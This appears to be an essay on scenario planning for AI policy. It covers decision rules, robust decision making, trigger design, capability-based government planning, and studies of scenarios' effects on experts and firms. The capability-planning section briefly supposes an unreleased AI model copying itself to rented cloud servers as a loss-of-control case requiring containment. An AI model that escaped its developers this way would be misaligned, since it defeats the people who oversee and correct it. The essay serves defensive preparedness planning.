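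If the regulator minimises its largest regret, considering an extra policy can change its choice among the others, even if it rejects the new one. Suppose someone proposes a fourth policy that scores 9 in Flood and 0 everywhere else. Its largest regret is 8, so the regulator rejects it. But it raises B's regret in Flood to 9, while C's largest regret is still 6, so the regulator switches from B to C.

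Expected value depends on the probabilities, which planners dispute. The regulator's estimates in the earlier example were 30% for Utilities, 20% for Workshops, 35% for Gatehouse and 15% for Flood. With these estimates, B scores 3.9, C 3.4 and A 2.8. If the official who expects slow progress raises the probability of Flood and keeps the other three scenarios in proportion, A loses its lead over B once Flood passes about 12%. The regulator may find it easier to judge whether Flood is more or less likely than 12% than to settle on an exact figure. Expected value also lets gains elsewhere offset a ten-point loss, which would be wrong if the loss were irreversible.

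Many planners start without scores. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) describes how American transport agencies got them from experts. Each expert worked within one scenario, divided 100 points among proposed roads, ports and railways according to how useful they would be in that scenario, and vetoed one to three of them as wasteful. The groups then compared results. They considered an investment robust if it was useful in all or most scenarios and wasteful in none.

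### Finding where a policy fails

Four scenarios can show that a policy fails in some futures, but not the exact conditions under which it starts to fail. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND proposed a method for finding those conditions, called robust decision making, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). It starts with a policy and a computer model of the world the policy would operate in. The analyst runs the model thousands of times with different assumptions, marks the futures in which the policy misses a stated goal, and looks for the conditions those futures share. The analyst then changes the policy to cope with those conditions and runs the model again.

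Suppose the regulator tests Policy B in 10,000 computed futures, and it fails in 1,200. A search program finds that 1,000 of those failures occur in the 1,250 futures where AI systems can work alone for more than a month and open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than four months. These conditions describe a scenario much like Flood, but with boundaries that the regulator can measure. The regulator adds an emergency fund for hospitals and banks, to be released when the gap between open and closed models falls below four months. In the next run, the policy fails in 400 futures. The regulator can look for what those futures have in common, or decide that preventing the remaining failures would cost too much.

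Planners using intuitive logics write the scenarios before they test a strategy, whereas here the test produces the scenarios, so they necessarily matter to the decision. The 1,200 failures don't mean the policy has a 12% chance of failing, because the analyst chose which assumptions to vary and how often to use each value. The results also depend on the model. The AI Futures Project's equations could supply dates for the regulator's futures, but nobody has a tested equation for whether a company will admit inspectors.

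### Signposts and triggers

The emergency fund depends on a signpost (the gap between open and closed models) and a trigger (the level at which somebody has to act). A trigger must leave enough time for the response. Suppose the regulator needs eighteen months to recruit and train inspectors, and wants them in place before AI systems can do a month of skilled work (about 160 hours) on their own. If time horizons double every four months, they will grow about 23-fold in that time, so the regulator has to start recruiting when the horizon is about seven hours. METR measured twelve hours on software tasks in February 2026, so the regulator would already be late.

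Sarma and colleagues separate measures that are worthwhile whenever advanced AI arrives, such as hiring people who can evaluate AI systems, from those that make sense only on a particular timeline, such as strict near-term safety requirements. Governments can begin the first kind now and use triggers to reconsider the second.

Sarma and colleagues also use different signposts for different policies. Security measures should respond to demonstrated AI capabilities, because a model that helps people design pathogens is dangerous even before anyone sells it. Policies on jobs can wait for observable effects on employment and wages, but governments need to build the systems for retraining and benefits years in advance.

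Sarma and colleagues' two triggers are AI completing software projects that take several weeks and AI doing more than half of AI research, but neither would start a policy automatically. They are wary of automatic trip wires because AI has already passed professional exams and crossed other thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and no single one changed policy dramatically. People disagree about what a milestone means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw. Sarma and colleagues instead suggest following several indicators, including performance on unfamiliar problems, the automation of AI research, productivity, the cost of training runs, and capabilities that affect national security.

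This is sensible advice about measurement, but a government that has only promised to reassess can keep putting off a decision. One compromise is to set a deadline and a default. For example, the emergency fund could become available sixty days after the gap falls below four months unless a minister explains in public why it shouldn't.

The trigger for AI research also needs a clearer definition. If AI writes 90% of a company's code, and coding takes up 40% of its researchers' time, AI has automated 90% of the coding but only 36% of the research work. Outsiders would have trouble checking either figure, as they do with METR's redacted report on Anthropic.

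### What a government would have to be able to do

Mengesha and colleagues apply the principles of robust decision making without a computer model. They argue that a government can more easily work out what it would need in a crisis than how likely the crisis is. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment, by contrast, excludes emerging risks more than two years away.

In capability-based planning, a capability combines an action with a target, such as containing an AI model that is already in use. If an unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud computers, someone has to detect it, an agency has to take charge, and officials need the legal power to make the cloud company shut it down. For each scenario, raters judge whether it calls for a given capability, how much the capability would help, what harm it would do, whether the response could succeed without it, and whether a competent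 government could improvise it in time.

A government then chooses a decision rule to rank capabilities. Under most of the rules in the pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that governments could therefore start on these before agreeing how much risk to accept. But the ranking changes if a government counts only capabilities that would alter the course of the crisis. Mobilising institutions then qualifies in 4% of scenarios and containing models in use in 32%, the highest share. A government that can fund only one of these two would still have to choose a rule.

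The pilot's ratings also differed widely between scenarios, even within one kind of threat. In some scenarios about losing control of AI, 12 of the 13 capabilities were rated indispensable, while in one scenario about concentrated power, none were. If this holds up, a ministry should plan around conditions, such as whether someone intends the harm, rather than write separate plans for "cyber" and "bio". However, the team chose scenarios to differ as much as possible within each kind of threat, so some of this variation comes from the selection.

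The finding on improvisation is more useful for setting a budget. For loss of control, 62% of the scenario-capability pairings involved a capability the government would need but couldn't improvise in time. For cyberattacks the figure was 36%, because existing institutions could provide more of what was needed. These figures come from the team's own judgements, and governments differ in what they can improvise.

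Governments already use this approach for other emergencies. The United States derived its Target Capabilities List from 15 national planning scenarios. Twelve of them involved terrorism, which skewed the list, and Mengesha and colleagues add that the scenarios kept shaping it long after the threats had changed. Britain's 2026 National Capabilities Assessment covered all 23 of the country's response capabilities. Neither programme has a set of AI scenarios, which Mengesha and colleagues hope to supply.

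### What scenarios do to people's judgement

Much of the case for scenario planning rests on company stories like Shell's. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, the parcel company UPS invested in retail locations because of a scenario called "Brave New World", which described a deregulated, globalised market very unlike the one UPS faced in 2001. But nobody can know what UPS would have done without the scenario, and companies have little reason to publicise scenarios that misled them.

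Schoemaker, in *Multiple scenario development* (1993), suggested that scenarios use one bias to counteract another. People find detailed stories more believable than they should, which may help them take seriously the futures that overconfidence makes them ignore. He ran two experiments on the width of people's forecast ranges and two on whether their beliefs were consistent with one another. Phadnis and colleagues report that, after using scenarios, his MBA students gave wider ranges in their forecasts of things like profit margins and market shares.

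Wider ranges are an improvement only if the original ones were too narrow. There was also no control group, so the students may have become less certain simply by thinking about the questions for longer. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) did use a control group, and found that psychology undergraduates who read one or more scenarios became more confident in fifty-year forecasts, such as those of world population and Chicago's murder rate. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because of the control group, or because the MBA students knew more about their subjects.

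Phadnis and colleagues then studied people who do this kind of planning professionally. At three workshops, executives, officials and other transport experts judged American freight investments over a thirty-year horizon. They answered the same questions before the workshop, after working with one scenario, and after seeing all of them. At an ocean port, 70% of the judgements changed between the first and last rounds, but average confidence barely changed, going from 81.1% to 81.4%. There was also no overall change in confidence at the state transport department's workshop.

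After working with one scenario at the port, experts who changed their minds about an investment became more favourable 63% of the time if it was useful in that scenario, and less favourable 69% of the time if it was wasteful. But the researchers had assigned the scenarios at random within each type of organisation, so the experts had no new reason to think their own scenario was more likely than the others. They had also been asked what the agency should do over the next thirty years, not what it should do if their scenario came true. This supports the worry that readers of a single vivid story, such as AI 2027, will start to plan as if it were the future. Experts who had been completely certain beforehand changed their minds only about half as often as the average.

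At the third workshop, experts chose between funding specific projects and more flexible options. The share choosing specific projects fell from 65% to 50% after they had seen several scenarios, as advocates of scenario planning would hope. But the 351 pairs of answers came from only 27 people, each judging 13 types of infrastructure, and the statistical test overstated the certainty of the result by treating the answers as independent. None of the workshops had a control group, and some people would have changed their answers anyway. The experts were not accountable for their recommendations, and they used the scenarios only once.

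Other studies come closer to measuring whether decisions improve. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, ran an experiment with 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when someone describes the same outcome as a gain or a loss. It also had a more positive effect on decision quality than traditional planning tools. Phadnis and colleagues note that the students rated the quality of their own decisions, and people who have worked hard on a decision may think better of it.

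In *Overcoming strategic persistence*, players of a business game who used several scenarios were more likely to abandon a strategy that had stopped working. Because players had to change strategy to succeed, the game can't show whether scenarios also lead managers to abandon strategies that still work. *The effects of scenario planning on perceptions of organizational agility* found no significant change in participants' perceptions of their organisation's agility.

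### Whether firms that look ahead do better

A company may have to wait years to learn whether its planning helped. Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis (2001) found that firms using scenario planning tended to grow faster and earn higher profits and returns on capital. But Phadnis and colleagues point out that successful firms may simply be more likely to use it.

Rohrbeck and Kum (2018), in *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance*, tried to avoid this problem by measuring how well firms prepared for the future in 2008 and how they performed in 2015. They invited 467 European multinationals, of which 135 took part and 83 gave usable answers. Managers rated their firm's foresight practices and how complex and changeable its market was. Rohrbeck and Kum classed the 36% of firms whose practices matched their needs as "vigilant", those that did more than they needed as "neurotic", and those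 that did less as "vulnerable" or "in danger".

By 2015, vigilant firms had an average profitability of 16%, compared with an industry average of 12%. They made up 63% of the most profitable fifth of firms in their industries and 24% of the least profitable fifth. Among the 42 firms with stock market data, the vigilant ones had grown in value by an average of 75% since 2008, compared with 25% for the whole group. Neurotic firms had lost 6%. This suggests that more foresight isn't always better, but even the full sample had only about 13 neurotic firms.

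In 2008 the most profitable firms were less well prepared than the least profitable ones. Rohrbeck and Kum reasonably take this as evidence that preparedness isn't just a sign of a well-run company. But firms that do badly in one year often recover for reasons unrelated to preparedness. This could explain part of the vigilant firms' rise, though it doesn't easily explain why they ended up ahead.

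The sample was also small, since the analysis of which firms rose or fell within their industry included only about twenty vigilant firms, about eight of which rose. Rohrbeck and Kum counted any difference above 15% as significant, a rule of thumb that does not show how easily chance could produce the result. They also looked for explanations in the histories of firms that had already risen or fallen as they expected, so these cases are weak evidence that foresight was the cause.

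Even if foresight did raise profits, the study would be weak evidence about scenarios in particular. Scenario analysis is only one of the practices the researchers measured, along with scouting for new technologies, working with start-ups and testing products. They sorted the practices into three groups and gave each firm the score of its weakest group, so a firm that was excellent at scenarios could still get a low score.

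A government that gives the same scenarios to many departments could run a stronger test by choosing at random which departments receive them first and comparing their decisions with those of the departments still waiting. To reliably detect a shift like the one from 65% to 50%, it would need about 170 people in each group if each person gave one answer, and few governments have 340 officials making comparable long-term decisions. Fewer would be enough if each official judged several proposals, as the transport experts did, and the analysis accounted for the correlation between one person's answers. The government could learn within months whether scenarios change decisions. To learn whether the new decisions are better, it would have to include some whose results it could see within a year or two.
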